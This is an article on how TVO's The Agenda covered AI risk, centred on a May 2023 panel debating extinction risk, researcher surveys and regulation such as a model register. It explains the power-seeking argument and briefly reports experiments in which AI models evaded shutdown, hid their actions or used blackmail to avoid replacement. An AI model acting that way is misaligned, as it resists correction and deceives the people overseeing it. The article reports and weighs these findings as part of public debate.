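# AI risk on TVO's The Agenda with Steve Paikin

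## Steve Paikin, The Agenda and its coverage of AI before 2023

*The Agenda with Steve Paikin* was the weeknight current affairs programme of TVO, Ontario's publicly funded educational broadcaster. It ran for nineteen seasons, from 25 September 2006 to 27 June 2025. During that time artificial intelligence grew from a research speciality into a large industry, and Paikin returned several times to the question of whether it was dangerous. The gravest danger discussed was existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. As early as 2009, Paikin interviewed guests who feared that AI threatened humanity, and in May 2023 a panel on the programme addressed that question directly.

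### Paikin and the programme

Paikin came to the subject as a political reporter. He covered Toronto City Hall for a local radio station in the early 1980s, and later the provincial legislature at Queen's Park for the CBC, Canada's national public broadcaster. TVO hired him in 1992 for a political series called *Between the Lines*. From 1994 he co-hosted *Studio 2*, a nightly magazine of interviews, debates and documentary segments, first with Mary Hynes and then with Paula Todd. Two weekly programmes shared the show's studio and production team. Paikin hosted *Fourth Reading*, which covered Queen's Park, for fourteen years, and in 1998 he helped create *Diplomatic Immunity*, which covered foreign affairs. TVO cancelled *Studio 2* in June 2006 and replaced it that September with *The Agenda*, which also absorbed the two weekly programmes. Between 2006 and 2022 Paikin also moderated three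 federal and five Ontario election debates.

Paikin was not a specialist in computing, and the programme did not need one. Each edition lasted an hour and covered at most two topics, so a single guest could have half an hour and a panel the full hour. Dan Dunsky, the producer who devised *The Agenda*, wanted an antidote to what he called "ammunition journalism", coverage that reduces every issue to yes or no and gives viewers ammunition for opinions they already hold. He said this in *The Long Game*, a profile of Paikin in the spring 2016 issue of the Ryerson Review of Journalism. Paikin put the same idea more bluntly in the profile, saying, "We really are sort of daring to bore you." He kept a few interviewing rules above his computer, which he admitted to breaking every day. One was "you paddle, I steer", meaning that the guest makes the argument and the host directs the conversation.

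Half-hour interviews suit a subject like AI risk because the case for worry has several steps, and a guest has time to explain them. The drawback is that Paikin, who hopes to leave viewers with more questions than they brought, is not going to tell them which guest is right.

The Ontario government owns TVO, which has been on the air since 1970 and exists to educate. Its producers do not have to chase advertisers, so they could take their time with a topic. About 630,000 Ontarians watched at least part of an average episode of The Agenda, according to RRJ, and most of them were over 55. By 2016 the programme had moved from live broadcasts to taping in advance, and its producers were making shorter segments that people could watch and share online, though they still gave a topic a full hour when they thought it deserved one.

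### Deep learning, and why Toronto mattered to it

The technology that later alarmed some of Paikin's guests owes much to a laboratory a few kilometres from TVO's studio. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, trains many-layered artificial neural networks on data. Geoffrey Hinton, who joined the University of Toronto in 1987, did as much as anyone to make it work. His slides for non-specialists, *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, describe two ways to get a computer to do something. The old way is to write a program that tells it exactly what to do. The new way is to have the computer imitate a network of neurons and then show it many examples of inputs with the right outputs. In one of his examples, the input is a photograph and the output is a caption describing a close-up of a child holding a stuffed animal.

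Each artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. The kind that Hinton drew, a rectified linear neuron, passes the sum on if it is positive and otherwise passes on zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers and the w's are the weights. Engineers arrange the neurons in layers, with the input at one end and the answer at the other, and the network stores what it learns in the weights.

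Hinton described two ways of finding good weights. The first is to change a single weight slightly, run the examples again and keep the change if the network does better. This works, but a large network has millions of weights and every change requires another full test. The efficient method, back-propagation, compares the network's output with the correct answer and sends the error backwards through the layers, which gives the effect of every weight on the error in one pass. All the weights can then be adjusted slightly to reduce the error. The error here is the objective function, the general name for the measure that training is meant to increase or reduce. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, and much of the later worry about AI stems from this.

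For decades most computer scientists thought neural networks were hopeless. They expected intelligence to come from logical rules applied to symbols, and they had some evidence for this view. In *Mr. Robot*, a Toronto Life magazine profile of Hinton, Onstad (2018) describes the Perceptron, a neural network machine of the late 1950s. The New York Times printed a prediction that it would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence, but it could barely tell left from right. According to Hinton's slides, neural networks lost out twice, first in the 1960s, when they had a single layer of features, and again in the 1990s, when other methods did better on the modest datasets of the time. From 2009 on, they began to outperform other methods, thanks to far more data and computing power and what Hinton called a few technical tricks.

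Much of the success of neural networks came in Canada. Hinton had left the United States partly because the Department of Defense paid for most AI research there. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which backs unorthodox science, offered him a salary and freedom, and the University of Toronto gave him a post. Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, told Onstad about a group of about ten students in the early 2000s who saw themselves as outsiders with a rare insight. The Toronto researchers had a breakthrough in speech recognition in 2009 and another in image classification in 2012, and a group at the University of Montreal followed with machine translation in 2014. Translation was the most surprising, since sentences are strings of symbols and linguists already knew many of the rules. The network instead turned a sentence into a large pattern of neural activity, independent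 of any language, and then turned that pattern into a sentence in another language.

In March 2013 Google paid $44 million for a company that Hinton had set up with Sutskever and another graduate student, Alex Krizhevsky, and Hinton began dividing his time between Google and the university. Dozens of his former students became prominent at Google, Facebook, Apple and Uber or in academia. New specialists who went to Silicon Valley could reportedly earn US$300,000 to US$500,000 a year, which no Canadian university could match, and Onstad described a decade-long brain drain.

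The Vector Institute, an independent non-profit laboratory that opened in Toronto in 2017, was the answer to it. Two entrepreneurs, Tomi Poutanen and Jordan Jacobs, and the Toronto professor Richard Zemel set out to raise the money, and they recruited the banker Ed Clark and several of Zemel's colleagues to help. Hinton, one of the founders, became chief scientific adviser. By his figures Ontario gave $50 million and about $20 million more for training, Ottawa about $40 million and industry about $80 million, "with almost no strings attached". He listed four goals:

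- to keep Toronto at the forefront of basic research and stop the brain drain;
- to develop applications, above all in health care;
- to educate the specialists that Ontario's industry needed;
- to encourage start-ups and advise local companies.

The list does not include safety. Hinton also named no dangers among the things he expected soon, which were neural networks that read most medical images, a phone app that diagnoses skin cancer, and personal assistants that can hold a conversation. The conversational assistants arrived with ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2017 Ontario's politicians saw deep learning as a local success that they could lose to California, and they treated it as industrial policy. But in 2019 a new provincial government cut $24 million from its funding of CIFAR and the Vector Institute.

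### AI on the programme, 2009 to 2016

*The Agenda* covered the subject before the AI boom. On 22 October 2009, Paikin hosted a special edition, "Robotics Revolution and the Future of Evolution", before a live audience at the Perimeter Institute, a centre for theoretical physics in Waterloo, Ontario. PIRSA's *The Agenda with Steve Paikin* (2009), an entry in the institute's archive of recorded talks, lists the start time as 8 p.m. The archive's citation for the recording, Belfiore, Lipson and colleagues (2009), *The Agenda with Steve Paikin*, gives the date as 23 October, probably because it uses Universal Time.

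The organisers advertised the panel with four questions: how robotics would change people's lives, whether AI-driven robots would put humanity on an accelerated evolutionary path, why anyone would want a more robotised society, and whether people had any choice about it. None of the questions was about extinction, and only the last expressed much unease. Three of the guests suited these questions well enough: the writer Michael Belfiore, the Cornell University roboticist Hod Lipson, and the novelist and blogger Cory Doctorow. In a post on his own website, Craphound's *Video from Quantum 2 Cosmos talks* (2009), Doctorow described the event as a panel on robotics and AI, and lots of fun.

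The fourth guest was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to his biography in PIRSA's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the institute worked on artificial general intelligence, self-improving AI and superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence is AI with the full range of human mental abilities, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Self-improvement might lead quickly from one to the other, because a system good enough at designing AI could design a better version of itself, which could do the same again. Yudkowsky had already argued in print that such a system would threaten everyone alive unless its makers first worked out how to give it the right goals. In 2009 the Toronto group had only just begun to get good results in speech recognition, and few academic computer scientists took Yudkowsky's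 argument seriously, so he was an unusual guest to seat beside a working roboticist on public television.

*The Agenda* did not make AI a regular topic. A podcast listing from early 2012, TVO's *The Agenda with Steve Paikin (Video)*, gives a fair idea of its usual topics. Two of the fifteen segments deal with a report on Ontario's finances, and others cover Toronto transit, the condominium market and the South China Sea. The segment closest to AI was about war by remote control. In it, Peter W. Singer of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, talked with Paikin about the growing use of unmanned military systems and the future of American drone warfare. The danger of drone warfare came from governments using machines against people and did not depend on superintelligence.

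Paikin held another panel on AI, "Rise of the Machines?", on 26 February 2015. Stephen Hawking had told the BBC the previous December that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates had also voiced concerns. Omohundro (2015), one of the four guests, wrote in *Ontario television discussion of the "Rise of the Machines?"* that the panel discussed the risks and benefits of AI and whether these men were right to worry. This was a shift from 2009, when the advertised subject had been how robots would change human life.

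The guests included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who was, with Hinton, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and Manuela Veloso, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Two others were known for their warnings about AI. James Barrat, a documentary maker, had published *Our Final Invention* in 2013, a book about how superintelligent AI could end the human era. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had supplied one of the central arguments for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous. Suppose a capable system has a harmless goal, such as winning at chess. It will win fewer games if someone switches it off and more if it has extra computing power, so it has a reason to resist being switched off and to acquire resources, even though nobody gave it either aim and it bears no one any malice. The same reasoning holds for almost any goal. Researchers now call this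 tendency power-seeking.

One strength of the argument is that it does not depend on how the system works inside, so it would apply to machines that nobody had yet built. A sceptic would question this generality, because the argument requires a system that pursues a goal across many situations and plans well enough to foresee being switched off. The neural networks of 2015 labelled pictures and transcribed speech, so a viewer that February could accept Omohundro's reasoning and still think the problem was distant.

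John Doyle, the television critic of The Globe and Mail, complained to RRJ a year later that *The Agenda* was often predictable because its guests had nothing contrarian to say. This does not fit its AI coverage well, since Yudkowsky, Barrat and Omohundro were about as contrarian as the subject allowed. Howard Bernstein, the producer who hired Paikin first at the CBC and later at TVO, objected that the programme did not try hard enough to find new female guests. The two AI panels support his objection, since Veloso was the only woman among the eight panellists. Neither panel included anyone from Hinton's group in Toronto.

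On 4 March 2016 the University of Toronto's media office directed readers to a video about Hinton and his work. Its notice, *The code that runs our lives* (2016), describes him as the professor whose deep learning research Google had acquired to power its search engine. The notice does not name the programme, so the video may or may not be one of Paikin's interviews. The description fits the way Hinton presented himself in those years, as a scientist whose unpopular idea had turned out to be right. As late as December 2018 he thought artificial general intelligence was nowhere close. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

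## The May 2023 panel on whether AI threatens humanity

On 11 May 2023 Paikin opened *The Agenda* by asking whether people needed to slow down on AI. Two events had prompted the question. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, had published the pause letter, and ten days before the broadcast Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google had become public.

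The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The signatories objected to a race to build ever larger models whose behaviour their makers could not explain or predict, but they did not want to halt AI research in general. The dangers they listed included propaganda, lost jobs and the replacement of humanity by nonhuman minds. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, and the institute's page now shows more than 31,000 signatures.

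Paikin had three guests. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and of strategic management at the University of Toronto, directed the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the university's centre for research on technology and society. She had signed the letter, although she was a senior policy adviser at OpenAI, one of the companies that would have had to pause. Pedro Domingos, professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Washington, had written *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book on machine learning. Jérémie Harris had co-founded Gladstone AI, a company that advises governments on the dangers of advanced AI.

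The University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management published a condensed transcript of the discussion. It does not show how Paikin divided the airtime, and its wording is not always exact. The transcript quotes Hadfield as wanting regulators to be "much more proactive" than they were with earlier technologies, while the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Risk and uncertainty*, an account of the same episode, quotes her as wanting them to be "a little bit more proactive".

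### Too fast, or not fast enough

Paikin relayed objections from one guest to another. Domingos said AI was not moving fast enough, since it might cure cancer and nobody wants that cure years late. He called the pause letter "a piece of hysteria". When Paikin put the cancer argument to Hadfield, she agreed about the benefits but said that medical researchers work under rules and run clinical trials, and that AI had outgrown whatever rules applied to it. Paikin then asked Domingos whether the lack of patient protection was a reason for care. Domingos thought the comparison was mistaken and said the drug approval system was itself causing deaths.

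Paikin used people who were not in the studio in the same way. He read out part of the letter, quoted Hinton, and later confronted Harris with a tweet by a prominent sceptic. This suits a host who is not a specialist, because other people supply the objections and each guest has to answer a good one. But a factual claim can go unexamined if no guest challenges it. In the transcript, for example, neither Paikin nor the other guests question Harris's claim about a survey of researchers.

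Harris worried about malicious use of AI and about catastrophic accidents of the kind that Hinton had begun to warn about. He said that malicious people would be able to do more damage with AI as it grew more powerful. According to Harris, China had used AI to interfere in Taiwan's elections, and people who could not program were already producing malware.

### Power-seeking and the objective function

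When Paikin asked whether AI posed an existential risk, Harris said that the argument had more evidence behind it than most people realised. Across several answers, he argued that companies were getting better results just by giving existing techniques more data and processing power, so they might reach human-level or even superhuman AI. A system that capable would tend to seek power because, as Omohundro had argued years earlier, power helps with almost any goal. Harris also said that people had never lived alongside machines smarter than themselves, so they had no experience to show that they could keep control of them.

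Domingos answered that human-level AI was still very far away. He expected it to arrive eventually, but noted that many researchers did not. He quoted Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, who had replied to Hinton that "AIs don't want anything." Domingos said that a machine-learning system may do things nobody predicted, but it does them to optimise a function that people have chosen. He compared this objective function to the steering wheel of a car, which a driver must be able to find even without understanding the engine.

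This is true as far as it goes, but choosing the function is where the difficulty lies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had explained why in a passage that researchers read and rated for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Suppose that the outcome of a system's actions depends on n variables but that its designers wrote an objective that mentions only k of them:

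maximise f(x₁, …, xₖ), where the outcome depends on x₁, …, xₙ and k < n

The objective doesn't keep the other n − k variables at sensible values, so the system will often push them to extremes if that raises f even slightly. A driving system told only to minimise journey time would speed past schools, because its designers did not include children's safety in f. Of the researchers who rated Russell's argument in 2022, 58 per cent thought it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 4 per cent thought the problem was not real. But 40 per cent considered it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

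The objective function also works as a steering wheel only during training, when engineers use it to adjust the network's weights. Afterwards, the network acts on whatever tendencies training has left in it, which may differ from what the engineers intended. Domingos offered a further safeguard, that AI is for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A sudoku puzzle fits that description, but people were already using chatbots to write long reports on economic policy, which are not easy to check. He conceded that the debate should be about what AI should optimise, which brought him closer to Harris than his tone suggested.

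Paikin then read out LeCun's tweet: "We can design AI systems to be both super-intelligent and submissive to humans." LeCun added that it was wrong to assume that intelligent beings will necessarily want to dominate, since this is not true even of humans. Paikin asked Harris why he assumed that a more intelligent AI would want to conquer humanity. Harris replied that he was inferring from research on power-seeking. He said that systems tend by default to look for positions that leave many options open, because options are useful for whatever objective they have.

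LeCun set out his view more fully in an interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site, before a debate in Toronto that June. He argued that evolution gave people, like baboons and chimpanzees, a drive for dominance because they are social species with hierarchies. Orangutans lack the drive, and engineers need not build it into machines. He regarded AI safety as an engineering problem, like making jet engines reliable, and expected people to start with systems less intelligent than themselves and improve them gradually. This is a good answer to the fear that machines will inherit human ambition, but it does not address Harris's argument, which requires only that a machine have a goal and enough foresight to see what would obstruct it. Their underlying disagreement was about whether engineers can reliably give a very capable system the goals they intend. LeCun was confident that they can, but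 he admitted that his own design for doing so did not yet exist. He also said that the language models of 2023 would be "intrinsically unsafe" if simply scaled up to human level, though he did not think scaling would get them there.

Harris made the evidence for power-seeking sound firmer than it was. In May 2023 it consisted mostly of theory, including proofs about idealised decision-makers, and of some early tests in which researchers asked language models how they felt about being shut down. More direct experiments followed in 2025 and 2026, when researchers set leading models to work as agents in simulated companies and computer systems. Some of the models evaded shutdown, hid what they were doing or used blackmail to avoid replacement. The researchers had designed many of these scenarios to elicit this behaviour, and the results varied a good deal with the model and the wording of its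 instructions. The experiments make it hard to dismiss the danger by arguing that AIs want nothing, since a program can evidently behave this way without wants in the human sense. But they do not prove Harris's claim that power-seeking is the default.

In autumn 2023, AI researchers surveyed for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) estimated how likely it was that at least some leading systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. The median respondent rated only one trait, "take actions to attain power", below an even chance. But 82 per cent thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, which was a large part of Russell's worry.

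### Stupid AI and autonomous agents

Domingos thought that talk of the Terminator distracted people from real dangers. One was malicious use, especially by totalitarian governments. He proposed "AI cops" to counter criminals. He thought the biggest current problem was incompetent AI that made important decisions and hurt people. "Stupid AI is unsafe AI," he said, arguing that making AI smarter would make it safer and that a moratorium would do the opposite.

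This is plausible for mistakes, since a better diagnostic program misses fewer tumours and a better hiring program rejects fewer good candidates. It works much less well for malicious use, which Domingos had just called a real risk, because a smarter model is also more useful to a criminal. It also doesn't help with power-seeking, which is a worry about competent systems.

Hadfield worried about what autonomous agents, programs that act on their own, might do to complex systems such as financial and labour markets. She said such agents were already trading shares and screening job applicants, and she asked how people could make sure that growing numbers of them did not wreak havoc. She did not expect a rogue AI to develop its own goals and set out to kill everyone. The harm she feared would not require superhuman intelligence or bad intentions, which makes her concern harder to dismiss as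 science fiction.

The havoc that Hadfield feared may not be as separate from existential risk as she suggested. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had led the call for a pause, told The Hub that humanity could lose control through ordinary competition. Companies that let AI make decisions would beat those that did not, and the same would go for armies and governments, until people were neither in charge nor economically necessary. On this view, the havoc could be an early stage of the outcome she doubted.

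### The 48 per cent

Harris told viewers that 48 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI. He asked them to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

The figure comes from the AI Impacts survey of June to August 2022. The organisers wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17 per cent) replied. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Forty-eight per cent of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 10 per cent.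 The median was 5 per cent, and a quarter of respondents answered zero.

Harris therefore had the number right but left out the condition. The researchers were judging a technology that did not exist, over an unlimited period, and extinction was only an example of what "extremely bad" might mean. The plane comparison is misleading because aircraft engineers have test results and crash records, while these respondents were guessing about a machine that nobody had designed. It does still show that a small risk can be unacceptable, since few people would board a plane with even a 5 per cent chance of crashing.

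Grace and colleagues repeated the survey that autumn with 2,778 researchers from six publication venues, 15 per cent of those they contacted. The share who gave the worst outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell to 38 per cent. Three other questions asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents to each gave it at least a 10 per cent chance. Each respondent answered only one of the three.

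| Question | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad" | 5% (14%) | 5% (9%) |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | 5% (14.4%) |

Only the first row shows a clear drop, which is not enough to conclude that researchers had become less worried. The third row is also odd. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall, yet it received the higher median. This may be because different people answered the two questions, but small differences in wording also affect such answers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of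 existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked.

Critics have challenged the survey, for example in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A common suspicion is that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95 per cent of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or never about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 per cent, as everyone else. This is a good defence of the median as a record of opinion, but it does not make the opinion accurate. AI has since advanced faster than many of the same researchers forecast.

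Newer surveys have asked different questions. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which announces AI Impacts' 2024 survey, describes advanced AI in its full title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In late 2025, the 272 specialists surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged 18 of 24 risks to have more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. The survey counted a million deaths or US$100 billion in losses as catastrophic, which is far short of extinction. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35 per cent had told Grace and colleagues that slower progress would make them more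 optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but researchers do seem to have become more worried.

Domingos had told Paikin that most AI researchers do not think AI poses an existential threat. Harris's figure of 48 per cent is consistent with this, since it is not a majority and the median researcher thought extinction unlikely. But people usually call something a threat if it might happen, even if it probably won't. By that standard Domingos was wrong, or at least overconfident, because 58 per cent of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5 per cent or more.

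Domingos and Harris also disagreed about who worries most. Domingos said the most hysterical people were those furthest from using AI in practice, while Harris said people were more concerned the closer they were to the leading laboratories. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives Harris some support, since it found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. It is unclear whether learning about safety makes people more concerned, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it.

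### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Hinton and Bengio, two of the three scientists who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for deep learning, were by then on Harris's side of the argument. Neither was on the panel, so Paikin asked his guests about Hinton. Hadfield, who had Hinton on her institute's advisory board, said that recent advances had surprised him. As she understood him, he thought that so much uncertainty called for study before anyone pushed further ahead, but he did not claim to know that there was an existential risk. Domingos called Hinton a great researcher but also an anarchist and "a bit other-worldly", and warned against reading too much into his words.

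Hadfield was right about the uncertainty. "Nobody really knows what's going to happen," Hinton says in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, where he describes himself as just sounding the alarm. But her summary was milder than his warnings. Goodyear, in *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"*, reports that Hinton told CBC Radio it was conceivable that advanced AI could take over, and that this "would mean the end of people". Two days before Paikin's panel, in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), the presenter Christiane Amanpour introduced him as believing the threat might be even more urgent than climate change.

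Domingos attributed Hinton's warning to his temperament, but Hinton had given a reason for it. In a clip that Democracy Now! broadcast on 1 June, Hinton said he had always assumed the brain was better than computer models, but had suddenly realised the models might already be better. If so, superintelligence could come much sooner than he had expected. LeCun, who disagreed with Hinton, similarly told The Hub that Hinton used to think human-level AI was 50 or 100 years away and now thought it might be about 20. This revised forecast could be wrong, but viewers who heard only Domingos would not have learned of it.

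Bengio, who had sat on Paikin's 2015 panel, was campaigning too. He had signed the pause letter, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec AI institute he founded. Three days before the broadcast, he was a guest on the CBC podcast *Front Burner*. Metacast's listing for the episode, *AI ‘godfather’ on the tech’s global threat* (2023), mentions his call for a pause. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), he and Tegmark argued on 22 June that AI research posed an existential threat, debating LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. LeCun thought Bengio was more concerned about nearer dangers than about a superintelligence taking over the world.

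Hinton and Bengio had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* at the end of May, before that debate. The one-sentence statement names reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October, Hadfield joined them and 21 other experts on a paper calling on governments and large technology companies to act on AI, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*.

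## What the May 2023 panel proposed, and what Canada did

Paikin's three guests also discussed what governments should do about AI. They agreed more on this than their dispute over extinction suggested. They differed mainly over timing and over whether governments should regulate AI models or only how people use them.

### The pause and the drug comparison

Domingos also said that he and most AI researchers worried more about the harm that needless "restrictions, regulations and moratoria" might do than about extermination. His argument that a pause would delay cures has some force, since nobody counts the patients who die waiting for a treatment that doesn't exist yet. But the pause would have been short and would have covered only the largest new models. Most medical AI in 2023 was smaller, specialised programs, which hospitals and drug companies could have gone on developing. A pause would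 have led to deaths only if the next general-purpose models were going to speed up medical research, which was possible but which Domingos did not show.

Domingos's complaint that drug approval leads to deaths did not fully answer Hadfield's point about clinical trials. Slow approval is a reason to speed up the system, and he did not propose selling untested drugs. His better objection was that AI is the wrong kind of thing to approve. In the transcript from the Rotman School of Management, he compares regulating AI to regulating quantum mechanics or mechanical engineering. He said that "regulating AI itself doesn't make sense," but that governments should regulate specific applications of AI, as they do nuclear power, cars and planes.

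In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) answers this view more fully than she had time to on television. She argues that a large model is not simply science or mathematics, because companies design and sell it. Governments regulate electricity directly, as well as the appliances that run on it, so that people can build on a stable supply. She adds that nobody can yet predict from a model's design how it will behave. In one experiment she cites, a model given extra training on insecure code also began advising people unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman. A regulator who looked only at the coding application would have had no reason to test for that. Domingos's approach has a practical advantage because people broadly know what a safe car or a fair hiring decision looks like, whereas Hadfield concedes that there is no established science yet for measuring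 the risks of a general-purpose model.

Hadfield had signed the pause letter, but she told Paikin that she did not think it essential to stop and did not believe people were on a precipice. She signed to start a public conversation. She was bothered that a few private laboratories were deciding how to train their models, when to release them, to whom and with what limits. She wanted the public to make those decisions democratically, with expertise from outside engineering. Wanting a public conversation is an odd reason to sign a demand for a halt, and it suggests that the letter's long list of names is weak evidence of how many people wanted one. The laboratories did not stop, but the letter led to the televised debate between Hadfield and Domingos.

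Domingos instead praised OpenAI for putting AI in everybody's hands so that everybody could find the bugs, which he preferred to leaving the job to a committee of experts. Public release uncovers many faults and works well when a company can fix them before they do much damage, but it works badly for dangerous knowledge, because the first person to discover that a chatbot will help design a weapon may want the weapon.

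### Why not use it first and learn?

Paikin then asked why AI should be different from earlier inventions. He said people did not know what the printing press, the cotton gin, the steam engine or the Internet would do until they had used them for a while.

Harris returned to his point that people had never lived with machines smarter than themselves, and added that human intellect had been the one constant in history. Domingos welcomed the uncertainty. He said the best uses of a technology are often ones nobody anticipated, and that people work to improve the good uses and contain the bad ones. He thought people's ability to use AI and come to terms with it would limit its progress more than the technology would.

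Hadfield thought AI was moving too fast for people to release it, find out how it worked and only then decide how to regulate it. She had seen ChatGPT do in a few minutes legal work that would usually take a lawyer a week, and she thought a general-purpose technology could have that effect in every market. The many rules on building and driving cars, she said, took 50 years to develop, and there were almost none at the beginning.

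A supporter of waiting could use the same example, since people drove cars before regulating them and few would wish cars away. Learning from use is reasonable when the early harm is small enough to survive and slow enough to correct. It went badly with the cotton gin, which is also on Paikin's list. The gin made slave-grown cotton far more profitable in the American South, and people who saw the harm could not stop it quickly because a whole economy had come to depend on it. Hadfield's reply is the easiest of the three to accept because it depends only on AI spreading faster than legislators can work, whereas Harris's depends on machines surpassing people.

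### A register of large models

Hadfield's main proposal was a national register of AI models. She pointed out to Paikin that every corporation gives the government an address and the name of someone responsible, and that owners register their cars, but governments had no such view of AI. Two months later, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, explained how a register could work. Only developers of the largest models would file, and the threshold would start at or slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4. In her 2026 article, Hadfield lists what each of them would have to tell the government:

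- the model's size, measured by its number of weights and by the computing power and data that went into training it;
- the nature and sources of the training data;
- the tests the developer has run on the model's behaviour and safety;
- what the developer knows about its capabilities and risks.

The developer would keep the model and the data files, and officials would treat the disclosures as confidential. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, propose that developers report before releasing a model to the public. Their longer proposal, *AI Model Registries* (2024), adds the model's architecture to the information the government would collect.

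Developers could register a model without passing any test, but they would face penalties, including removal from the register, for giving false or inadequate information. The law would forbid anyone to deploy or use an unregistered model. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as an employer has to check that a new worker may legally work in the country. The rule would therefore affect foreign developers through their customers, which matters in Canada, where people mostly use American models.

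Hadfield also sees the register as an off-switch. If one developer reported a dangerous capability that its rivals had not yet tested for, officials could ask the rivals about it and suspend the registration of any model that had it. Customers would then have to stop using that model, and their software might check a model's status every time it sent a request. The switch would work less well for models that anyone can download, since a copy on a private computer keeps running after a suspension. The register also would not reveal a danger that the developer had missed.

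Domingos told Paikin that regulating in advance was "almost guaranteed to be a mistake", because nobody knew what a real AI would look like. This is a good objection to detailed safety standards but a weaker one to a register, which sets no standards. A register is also one way to "ask questions before we shoot", as Domingos said people should.

Hadfield had advised OpenAI since 2018 and so had an interest to declare. In the transcript, she tells viewers only that she works with people there. Her proposal would have put new duties on OpenAI, which counts against the suspicion that she was protecting it, although the paperwork would have been a small burden for a company of that size.

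### Regulators' own AI and the price of computing

Domingos thought that no fixed set of rules could keep up with AI, so he wanted governments to have their own AI systems to deal with those of Google and Amazon. He said this was already starting to happen in financial markets. A regulator's program might, for example, scan millions of trades and flag the suspicious ones for an official. But Domingos also said that an AI system needs an objective function, so somebody would still first have to set rules for what the regulator's system should treat as a violation.

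Hadfield agreed that it would take AI to regulate AI, and wanted a competitive industry to supply the regulatory AI. She had developed this idea, which she calls regulatory markets, with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The government would set an outcome, such as self-driving cars having fewer accidents than human drivers. It would then license several private firms to work out the technical requirements, and each AI company would choose one of these firms and meet its requirements. Competition should encourage the firms to invent better tests, but it could also encourage them to be lenient, since the companies they oversee are their customers. The scheme therefore needs a government that checks the results and is willing to withdraw licences.

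Harris, who spoke last, said that the most advanced AI required processing budgets in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this gave governments "a bunch of counter-proliferation levers". He named none in the transcript, but the logic is familiar from nuclear materials. If only a few organisations can afford the computing power, a government can find them, watch large purchases of chips and block some of them. But chips and training methods improve, so a capability that costs hundreds of millions of dollars one year costs much less a few years later. Computing costs can therefore slow the spread of a dangerous capability but probably can't prevent it.

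He also praised OpenAI for inviting outsiders to audit its models for power-seeking and for abilities that criminals could use. Outside auditors have less reason than the developer to overlook a problem, but a company that invites them can also stop inviting them or limit what they see. With a register, the government would at least know which companies had run such tests.

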